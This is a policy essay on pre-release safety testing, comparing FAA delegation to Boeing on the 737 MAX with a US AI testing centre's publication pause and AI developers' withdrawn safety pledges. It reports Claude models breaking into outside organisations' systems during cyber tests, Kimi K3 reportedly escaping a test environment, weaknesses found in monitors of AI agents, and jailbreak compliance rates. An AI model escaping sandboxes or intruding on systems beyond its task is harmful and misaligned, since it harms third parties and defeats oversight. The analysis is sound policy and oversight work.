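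## Judging pre-release testing: aircraft certification and US government tests of AI models

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft designs before airlines can fly them, but it has long let manufacturers' own employees do much of the checking. Readers of a disclaimed audit opinion learn that nobody finished the audit, but airline passengers have no similar way to find out who checked an aircraft's design. The public learned how little the FAA had understood about one critical system on the Boeing 737 MAX only after two of the planes had crashed.

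### How Boeing came to check its own aircraft

The FAA does not have enough engineers to examine every part of an airliner, so Congress lets it appoint private individuals to do some of the work. For decades the FAA chose and supervised these people itself, although manufacturers often paid them. In 2005 it created a programme that let companies select and manage these people themselves, and Boeing joined in 2009. By the time of the 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees belonged to the unit that acted for the FAA, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

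The FAA relied largely on Boeing to tell it what was new or risky about the aircraft. This weakened an otherwise reasonable case for handing routine checks to Boeing's engineers, who knew the aircraft better than anyone. Delegating those checks should have freed FAA staff to concentrate on whatever was new or risky.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which could push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing therefore added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. It relied on a single sensor. During flight testing in 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit on each tail movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Some FAA flight test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training told the Transportation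 Department's inspector general that they had not known about it. With the FAA's agreement, Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

A House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator in 2012. Boeing had assumed in its safety case that pilots would respond in about four seconds. At least four of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew of the result, and none of them told the agency. In 2021, to settle a criminal charge, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

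Measured by the six components, Boeing had complete access and plenty of expertise but lacked independence. The FAA kept its authority to refuse a certificate but could not use it against a hazard it had not understood. An international panel of regulators concluded in 2019 that information about MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that were not in contact, and that the agency could not judge Boeing's certification work independently.

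### Regulators who could have looked sooner

Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, and its Canadian counterpart, Transport Canada, each had the legal power to refuse the MAX, so they could demand whatever information they wanted from Boeing. Both also had capable engineers. But under agreements with the United States, they accepted most of the FAA's findings and examined only selected points themselves, and both approved the MAX in 2017. This arrangement spares manufacturers from repeating the same tests for every country, and it works as long as the first regulator has really done the checking.

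Foreign regulators did not change their approach even after the first crash. The FAA reminded pilots how to deal with an unwanted nose-down movement, and other regulators passed on the instruction while Boeing worked on new software. In December 2018, an internal FAA analysis estimated that without a fix there could be as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The House committee made that estimate public a year later. Foreign regulators might have acted differently if they had seen it at the time.

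Other regulators moved quickly after the second crash. China grounded the MAX on 11 March 2019, the day after the accident, and EASA did so on 12 March. Canada followed on 13 March, a few hours before the United States. EASA then reviewed the whole flight control system instead of MCAS alone, and both EASA and Transport Canada sent their own pilots to fly the modified aircraft. Both regulators let crews silence a false stall warning that might distract them, which the FAA's approved procedures did not allow. EASA also got Boeing to agree to develop another source of data to back up the sensors. The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, and Transport Canada and EASA did so in January 2021.

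So foreign regulators stepped in only after two disasters. Their standing powers made the response fast and thorough once it began, but did not prompt it. They had the motive, money, access and legal power that a successor needs, but they did not know that anything needed replacing, because delegation had left no visible gap and they assumed the FAA was doing its job. A regulator abroad is therefore a better safeguard if it examines some designs in depth every year, whether or not it suspects a problem. EASA's director drew much the same conclusion in January 2021, when he said the agency would carry out more of its own reviews of American designs. That change was a response to the FAA's failure, so it counts as partial re-supply.

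### Powers taken back and partly returned

In November 2019, the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the airworthiness certificate that each new MAX needs before delivery. In 2022 it did the same for the 787, after a series of production faults. These certificates confirm that an individual aircraft matches the approved design, so taking them back did not address the mistakes in approving MCAS. Congress dealt with those mistakes in a December 2020 law. The FAA must now approve the people a manufacturer picks to act on the agency's behalf, and it may not delegate decisions about certain critical new features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

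The FAA continued to delegate certification work to Boeing. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX 9 in flight because bolts were missing. The FAA limited Boeing's production and sent more inspectors to its factories, and the agency's head told senators that it had been too hands-off and relied too much on auditing paperwork. The FAA renewed Boeing's authority to act on its behalf for three years from June 2025. From late September 2025, it also let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft, alternating weeks with the FAA. If both record faults in the same way, the FAA can compare the faults found in its weeks with those found in Boeing's before delegating more.

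### A testing centre with three names

No federal law requires an American developer to have an AI model certified before release. The nearest thing to a federal tester is a small centre in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its core work remained largely the same after the first renaming, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The three names therefore refer to the same organisation.

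The centre tests whether models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological and chemical weapons. It depends on voluntary agreements with developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in August 2024 and have since renegotiated them, as MeriTalk reported. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. Under the terms in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the government can test models before and after release. Developers frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what a model can do without them. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and some testing can take place in classified settings.

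According to the same announcement, the centre had "completed more than 40 such evaluations" by May 2026, some of them on models that were still unreleased. It had published only a handful, though some accounts wrongly say it published 40. In late 2024 it released the results of joint tests with its British counterpart on one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model. Its later reports include assessments of three Chinese models: one from DeepSeek in September 2025, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, which it tested that November, and DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026.

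NIST (2025) found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. A baseline for the centre should record testing and publication separately, because testing was frequent while publication was rare and mostly about foreign models.

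### The order of 2 June and the instruction to stop publishing

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a separate review of AI models. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to design it. They had to consult NIST, but the order contains no mention of the centre. The review works as follows:

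1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, using classified tests of the model's cyber capabilities.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

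Every step is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing requirement. The order covers only cyber capabilities, whereas the centre also tests for biological and chemical risks. The 30 days end at the release to trusted partners, not the public release, so the government may see a model more than a month before ordinary customers do. The order does not direct the centre to stop publishing.

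A week later, on 9 June, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the story, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. The centre was expected to go on testing models and working with other agencies.

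The reported reason was concern that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. This is a serious reason to keep some results secret. A detailed account of what a model can do with its safeguards off might help an attacker choose which model to use and which tasks to try. The concern is a weaker reason to withhold a short summary, or a finding that a model refuses most dangerous requests. Officials could have published a summary and kept the details classified.

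### What stopped and what did not

The instruction did not end publication at once. The centre finished testing GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 8 July and released its findings on 17 July, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). On 23 July the centre and the UK AI Security Institute published a joint assessment of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which they updated on 12 August.

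NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in browser software, it never gained the ability to run arbitrary code, while the best models did so on about 20. The testers warned that the evaluation was preliminary and that their simulated network had no active defenders.

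The testers also published before any damage became irreversible. Moonshot AI already offered the model to users and planned to make it available for download by 27 July. Network defenders therefore had about four days' notice that anyone might soon be able to run a model that could attack small, poorly defended systems. They had this notice even though the testers could not have stopped or delayed the release.

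The table sets out what the centre has published.

| Type of publication | Before June 2026 | June to August 2026 | September to November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assessments of American models | Two joint reports in late 2024 | None found | None found |
| Capabilities and safeguards of Chinese models | Several reports | GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 | None found |
| Propaganda and censorship in Chinese models | Included in the 2025 DeepSeek report | Absent from the main findings | None found |
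| Guidance for developers and testers | Regular | Not clear | New guidance on preparing for incidents |

The centre could still publish reports on at least some Chinese models in July, though apparently not on propaganda. This explains how members of Congress could complain in August about blocked reports and also quote a new one. Officials may have exempted Chinese models from the start or approved each report separately. Either would make sense, because the centre can download open Chinese models without promising anyone confidentiality, while it tests unreleased American models under agreements that restrict what it may reveal.

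Security alone does not explain the pattern so well. Anyone can run a downloadable model with its safeguards removed, so a report on what it can do is at least as useful to an attacker as a report on a model that runs under a company's controls. The centre also included some results for American models in the July reports, for comparison.

By November the centre "has stopped publishing its research", according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). This is slightly too broad, because in mid-November the newest item in NIST's list of AI news was the centre's guidance on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing. The Associated Press account fits the evidence on model assessments, but four months without a published assessment would prove little by itself. After the centre tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, about five months passed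 before it released its next major assessment of a Chinese model, even though it had not been told to stop.

### Testing that outsiders cannot see

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that two people familiar with the centre's work said it was still testing models. If they are right, most of the function continues and the centre has dropped only publication. The other components of the function need checking too.

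Access still depends on the developers' consent. In May, the Commerce Department removed web pages about three of the agreements without explanation, but this does not show that the agreements ended. The centre's staff have a strong reputation and include Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on making models behave as intended, but the centre has struggled to keep a director. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in April, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has been the centre's acting director since then (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

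The centre has probably become less independent. Two former officials told the Associated Press that a White House office had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that political appointees could soften findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could be true, and while reports stay secret, nobody outside the government can compare the testers' findings with what officials did about them.

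Coverage since May is unknown. Coverage may have been inadequate even before the instruction, because testers still lack a standard way to examine AI agents. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate them, told the Associated Press that older methods look only at the result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight. A tester who does not read the agent's steps can miss a serious mistake.

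The centre never had authority over developers, but the government as a whole has some. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the last restrictions on 30 June, after talks that senators described in a letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026). The centre had apparently tested the model days before the ban, but Transformer concludes that its evaluations had little influence on the outcome. The government's power to stop a release is of limited use if it does not base the decision on the tests.

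Secret testing can still prevent harm, because a developer that learns privately of a dangerous fault can fix it, and the agreements are meant to encourage this. But the public can no longer use or check the results. For example, a hospital cannot consult them when choosing between models, and an outside researcher cannot point out the testers' mistakes.

### Who else publishes results

Several other bodies publish tests of AI models, though not necessarily because the centre stopped.

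| Supplier | What it publishes | Access | Began in response? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK AI Security Institute | Cyber tests of open models; findings that developers include in their own reports | Free for open models, otherwise by agreement | No |
| Developers | System cards for their own models | Complete | No |
| Private and academic evaluators | Test methods, results and incident reports | Free for open models, otherwise by invitation | No sign of it |
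| Another NIST programme | Grades for performance in selected areas, once it has results | Not clear | No sign of it |
| The review under the June order | Nothing so far | By agreement, up to 30 days | Not designed to publish |

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is the strongest candidate. It has tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it chose because they were likely to be among the openly available models with the strongest cyber capabilities. AISI uses short tasks at four levels of difficulty to measure particular skills, and simulated networks to see whether a model can sustain a long attack by itself. It planned to run the same tests on Kimi K3 as soon as anyone could download it.

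The British institute has far more money than the American centre, almost six times as much according to Transformer and about eight times according to the Associated Press. The ratios differ mainly because the Associated Press counts only the centre's regular budget of $10 million a year, while Transformer adds half of a two-year $10 million loan. Both ratios put the British institute's funding between $80 million and $90 million a year.

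AISI was already testing models and publishing results before June, and there is no sign that it did more because the Americans had to stop. In the terms used for the electric heaters, it contributes to coverage but not to re-supply. It also has less power than the aviation regulators that reviewed the MAX. EASA could keep an aircraft out of Europe until Boeing answered its questions, but AISI has no direct regulatory powers and sees unreleased American models only if developers agree. Its advantage is that it already examines models before anything has gone wrong, as EASA could have done with the MAX.

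Developers publish system cards, which describe how a model performed in safety tests. Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable and OpenAI's for GPT-5.6 both list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that the American centre found. Transformer takes this as a sign that AISI does the work better. That is possible, but the American findings might also have been classified, or the developers might have chosen not to include them. A system card can show that an outsider tested a model, but it is much less useful for learning what the developer left out.

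Private evaluators can test a model without the developer's permission if anyone can download it. In August, security researchers reported that Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment and reached the open internet. Carnegie Mellon University created the browser tests that the two governments used on the same model, and other laboratories can run them too. Evaluators need an invitation to test unreleased American models, as METR and Redwood Research did at OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host outside evaluators, but they can limit an evaluator's access or drop the evaluator entirely.

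The other NIST programme began on 27 July, less than two months after the instruction, but there is no evidence that the pause on reports prompted it, and it comes from a different division of NIST. According to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026), it will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. Grading performance is a different task from looking for dangerous capabilities.

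The review under the June order comes closest to an official successor, though even if it works perfectly it will not restore what the public lost. Some officials told the Wall Street Journal that the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing. The NSA has great expertise in cyberattacks and may do this part of the testing better. The White House said on 3 August that the framework was final, but *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House had not released the document, the measures it would use or a starting date. A proposal from the Federation of American Scientists criticises the lack of qualified outsiders who could catch errors in the classified tests, and suggests that federally funded research centres take on the role.

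As of November 2026, public government assessments of American models had no known successor. The centre had published few of its 40 evaluations, so the loss is smaller than that number suggests. It could become more serious if the centre would otherwise have published more as models grew more dangerous.

### Requests to resume

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected first. In a letter of 26 June to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, released by Senator Budd's office (2026), he asked them to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". He supported the NSA's part in the new review and wanted the two bodies to work together. He argued, mainly on commercial and strategic grounds, that public reports help private researchers improve their own tests and have shown American businesses the security flaws in DeepSeek's models.

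Budd's letter also slightly misreads the order. He writes that it lets the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. The order has the director decide which models qualify, but says only that the agencies running the process should share assessments "as appropriate".

On 3 August, five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain who evaluates models under the order and whether independent experts can take part. They worried chiefly that sudden restrictions, such as those on Anthropic, might drive customers to Chinese models. Ten days later Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He asked Lutnick to explain by 1 September the blocked reports, the missing web pages and the changes of leadership (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026).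 He objected in particular to the end of published findings on Chinese propaganda, because the administration's own AI plan had directed the centre to study it and publish evaluations as appropriate.

OpenAI also called for a stronger centre, but about a week before the Wall Street Journal reported the pause. Its statement cannot have been a response to that report, although people sometimes list it with the objections. OpenAI also has an interest in the matter, because a well-funded government tester with no power to block a release can reassure customers without hindering a developer.

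Some members of Congress want to give the centre a legal basis, which would make it harder for a future administration to close. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in June, would do this and raise the centre's funding to $20 million. A more ambitious draft would provide $100 million and require leading developers to have a licensed outside auditor, though they would not have to follow the auditor's advice. Both were still proposals when Transformer described them.

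In November the centre had an acting head and a budget of $10 million, and nobody had said publicly when its reports might resume. The White House did not answer the Associated Press' specific questions about the centre. Officials pointed instead to the president's new Super Intelligence Force and to a report on AI risks that he had commissioned from his science advisers. In September Trump had asked leading AI companies to police themselves under a voluntary pact, but the administration had not said how it would check whether they did.

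## Judging what replaces safety commitments that AI developers drop

Government testers get access to an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. Some safety functions are even harder for outsiders to take over, because the developer performs them alone or has only promised to perform them. For example, a company can promise to stop training any model that it can't make safe. If it withdraws that promise, outsiders usually lack the access to tell when it should stop and the power to make it stop.

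### The old pledge and the new one

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It committed Anthropic to introducing stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called this a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. If a model in training became too capable for the security in place, Anthropic wrote, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". That standard was meant to stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing a model. The 2023 original, which PC Gamer quotes, said less directly that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" when safety procedures fall behind.

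A footnote in version 2.2 of the pledge also allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a rival passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

Version 3.0 replaced this policy on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals' actions from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". That wording is still in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

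Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both of which involve "highly capable" models. These are models that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that bring about a dramatic acceleration in AI progress:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
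- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause in any other circumstances. That freedom is worth much less to outsiders than a promise to pause, because every developer is already free to pause.

### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' reply

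Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives a collective action problem as the main reason for the change. If one company stopped to improve its safeguards and others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic concedes that this has not yet happened. An executive told TIME, in remarks quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

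In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that the thresholds had proved hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. More powerful models were available before longer laboratory trials ended. Anthropic also said that governments had moved slowly and that no company could meet the strictest security standards alone.

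In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of the research organisation GovAI note that the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. They accept that the collective action problem is real, but argue that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have pushed governments and rivals into solving that problem. Reporting that the risk is unacceptable and then justifying the model's release anyway would not have the same effect. They also argue that a company that thinks only collective action will work should be campaigning harder for regulation.

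Williams and Freund viewed the change more favourably after studying it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer honesty about this to a promise the company would not keep. The blogger thezvi is less forgiving, and argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that going back on a promise does harm even when there are strong reasons for it. In a later post, thezvi adds that many people had relied on the promises when making important decisions.

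It is hard to say how much protection the pledge gave. Anthropic says the old policy pushed it to develop better filters against chemical and biological weapons, which is plausible but is the company's own assessment. The rewrite removed a restraint on Anthropic's future conduct but, as Williams and Freund stress, did not lower any safeguard already in place. Another company can't replace that restraint by making the same promise, because its promise would bind only itself. A replacement would have to be someone with the power to stop Anthropic, or an arrangement that made stopping more likely.

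### Reports in place of a promise

Anthropic has replaced its own dropped commitments mostly with information. It now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals it describes as public but not binding, and a Risk Report every three to six months. In the reports, which cover some models it uses only internally, Anthropic explains why it thinks the benefits of going ahead justify the risks.

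Anthropic has kept to its timetable so far, publishing the first report with the new policy in February and the second, which runs to 186 pages, in mid-August. A commentary on the second report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests and answers. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, and the discovery led it to revise its assessment of chemical and biological risk for the worse. Maintaining such filters is one of the few things Anthropic promises to do regardless of what its rivals do. The disclosure is a point in favour of the reports, since a company that wanted only good publicity would have left it out. It also shows that a safeguard can fail for eleven months when nobody outside the company can check it.

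Outside review is compulsory only when a report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out so much that a reader could not judge its conclusions. Anthropic's executives, its board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust decide whether the second condition applies. The trust is an external body that the company consults on changes to the policy. Since April it has also been able to request a review and has had to approve the reviewers, which makes the arrangement somewhat more independent.

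The board can change any of this after consulting the trust. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026. Most of the changes were small, and some strengthened the policy, but a promise that the company can revise this often is weak protection if its interests change.

### What rivals did

A rival could have preserved the restraint in the industry by adopting the old pledge, but few had anything like it to begin with. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, for a policy it has since replaced. A company that copied the best practice of each of its peers would have scored 54 percent, so impossible standards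 alone do not explain the low scores.

Most of the companies described pausing with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", and often did not make clear who would decide. The scores measure only what companies wrote, and a company with a vague policy may still behave carefully. But vague wording makes it almost impossible for outsiders to show that a company has broken a commitment.

The correct entry for the pledge itself is "no successor found, autumn 2026". There is no good evidence yet that Anthropic's withdrawal caused other withdrawals. Williams and Freund feared that rivals would use it as an excuse, and many of them had modelled their policies on Anthropic's. However, Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments were already getting weaker before February 2026, so a company that weakens its policy now might have done so anyway.

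One company's retreat could set off a chain reaction because companies now make their promises conditional on one another. Several developers measure their risk relative to competitors. Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and allow itself to relax them if rivals were lax, whereas it now starts lower and promises to do more if rivals do. If two equally advanced companies both follow the earlier rule, they start out strict and neither gives the other a reason to relax. Under the newer rule, each waits for the other to move, and they can stay at the lower level indefinitely, even if both would prefer the higher one.

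Developers have nevertheless paused without a pledge. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, and Anthropic then became the second leading developer to reveal a pause, as Nolan (2026) reported. OpenAI also wrote in August that a significant number of tasks involving its Astra models would stay paused until they met a stricter security standard. The companies were responding to their own security incidents and concerns, not to Anthropic's change of policy, so these pauses are not re-supply. Anthropic's old pledge was supposed to stop training before anything went wrong. Still, two competitors each halted part of their work for weeks without any rule requiring it. This suggests that a short, partial pause harms a developer less than the collective action argument might imply, though a year-long pause would be a much harder test.

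### Several weeks without outside cyber tests

Anthropic's pause also interrupted a safety function. On 30 July 2026, the company disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. The models were supposed to be solving hacking puzzles in a sealed environment, but they could reach the internet. They used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, according to PBS, and the earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic blamed a faulty set-up in an outside company's test environment, Reuters reported.

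Anthropic responded by halting all external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models for several weeks and briefly halting its own. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company also suspended the riskier parts of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for several weeks.

Stopping the tests was itself a safety measure, because the tests had become harmful. Anthropic's staff could soon measure a new model's hacking skills again, but for several weeks no outsider could confirm their results or catch what they had missed. Nobody else could take over this outside checking, because only Anthropic could supply its unreleased models.

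As with the electric heaters, the harm depends on which products went on sale untested. Suspending some of the training reduced the risk because fewer new capabilities were going unexamined, but some risk remained because models that had already finished training could still go on sale. An analyst should therefore ask which models came out between late July and the end of August, and when outsiders had last tested each one for cyber risks.

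Anthropic announced on 31 August that external tests had resumed. According to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, it had not finished its investigation but had moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had added a classifier to monitor training. Most reinforcement learning had restarted, but some high-risk training environments stayed closed until staff could review them. Outside testers now have to meet security requirements before they run an unreleased model without its cyber safeguards, according to a later Anthropic account of the incidents.

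External testing therefore lapsed for several weeks, until the original supplier restored access. The new requirements should make the tests safer, but they might exclude small evaluators that cannot afford the extra security. The number of organisations that test Claude models is therefore worth checking again after a year.

### Where OpenAI's superalignment team went

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, and Jan Leike led the team. Both resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products".

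OpenAI then dissolved the team and said it would spread the work across its other research groups. John Schulman, another co-founder, took charge of research on making models behave as intended, but in August he left for Anthropic. Leike had joined Anthropic in May to lead a team with much the same aim as his old one. Sutskever founded a company, Safe Superintelligence.

Other developers could take up only part of the function. Published research on controlling advanced AI can help every developer, whichever company pays for it. Leike's new team at Anthropic took up some of that research, partly because he had left OpenAI, which makes this a better example of re-supply than most. But a researcher at Anthropic cannot examine OpenAI's unreleased models or object when OpenAI's managers want to release one early. Only OpenAI could continue that work. It still employed safety researchers, but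 they no longer had a separate team with two senior leaders and a public claim on a fifth of the company's computing power. No other team is known to have inherited that claim.

### Evaluators inside the company

After the incidents of summer 2026, developers offered outsiders access closer to what their own staff have. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September that the company was "unilaterally committing" to host embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access to its systems, staff and documents. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise, and the heads of xAI and Microsoft expressed general support, according to Charnock and colleagues. Seven months earlier, Anthropic had refused to commit unilaterally to industry-wide safety standards. The two positions are compatible because hosting a few evaluators reduces a company's lead far less than stopping work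 does.

There is some evidence that such access helps. In March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several weaknesses the company had not known about. METR and Redwood's investigation at OpenAI was the only other example by September. Each involved very few people and a narrow set of questions.

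The Associated Press raised the objection that developers can limit evaluators' access or stop using them altogether. Brundage and colleagues had found in January that developers could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments. The closest evaluators have come to an answer is a statement by the AI Evaluator Forum, which endorsed the idea and set out minimum conditions for making it credible.

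Charnock and colleagues go further, recommending that evaluators work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every three months. A developer that refused a request for information would have to give its reasons, and the evaluators would state whether any redactions affected their conclusions. Evaluators would take serious unresolved concerns to the company's board or a similar body and, as the arrangement matured, to a government agency.

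None of this would prevent a company from ending the arrangement, but readers would notice a missing quarterly report. That is an advantage over a private agreement, which a company can let lapse without anyone knowing.

Even if developers agreed to audits on good terms, outsiders would still have to take much on trust for now. Brundage and colleagues grade audits of AI companies on four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, in which auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. The second gives auditors more access to confidential information, and Brundage and colleagues propose it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth. They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties and observe a waiting period before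 moving between auditing and the industry. They call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

### An accord and four laws

Governments have produced several arrangements that people could mistake for full replacements. The table shows the status of each in late 2026, alongside the companies' own offers.

| Proposed successor | In force? | What it covers | Who can end it |
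| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | Yes, with two published | The company's own account of its risks | Anthropic's board |
| Embedded evaluators | Promised, after two short trials | Whatever the developer agrees to | The developer |
| White House accord | Signed in September, but voluntary | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Any company, for itself |
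| California's SB 53 | Yes | Published safety frameworks and whether developers follow them | The state legislature, or Congress by overriding it |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Published safety plans and reports of serious incidents | As in California |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Audit duty from 2028 | A yearly outside audit of compliance with the law | As in California |
| EU AI Act | Commission's enforcement powers since August 2026 | Risk management for the most capable models sold in the EU | The EU's legislators |

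The accord is the weakest of the government measures. Six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed it with President Trump on 29 September. It includes an outside auditor, which could add independence, but a company could ignore or dismiss the auditor without breaking any law.

California's law gives a company's promises some legal force. Stelling and colleagues report that a developer can be liable for up to $1 million for each violation of its own safety framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. But because the developer writes the framework, it can remove an inconvenient promise, publish the new version with its reasons, and comply with what is left. The law is therefore better at making companies keep their current promises than at preventing them from withdrawing promises later. Anthropic also has a separate document for its legal obligations, so breaking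 a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy might not violate the law. New York's law, like California's, relies heavily on plans that developers write themselves.

Illinois will add the independent check that the other two states lack. Large developers will have to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law, which requires them, among other things, to publish a framework and explain how they use outside assessors. This duty is useful, and developers can't cancel it. But each company will choose and pay its auditor, as in many of the schemes that Raji and colleagues compared, and it could pass the audit with a framework that contains no promise to pause. The first audits are also more than a year away, and developers may release several generations of models before then.

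The European Commission has the strongest powers. It can demand documents from a developer, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires qualified independent evaluators to help test their models. The Commission's access, independence and authority therefore don't depend on the developer's goodwill. It is still unclear whether the Commission has enough expert staff, how many models it will examine, and how much it will publish. It has had these powers only since August, so an analyst should record them as available but not count them as protection until the Commission has completed a case.

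The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, before Anthropic changed its policy, so the Commission's powers add to coverage but are not a response to that change. The Act also leaves out the most unusual part of Anthropic's old pledge, which applied to training as well as release. The Commission can have a dangerous model taken off the European market, but the developer could still use it in its California offices to help build the next one.

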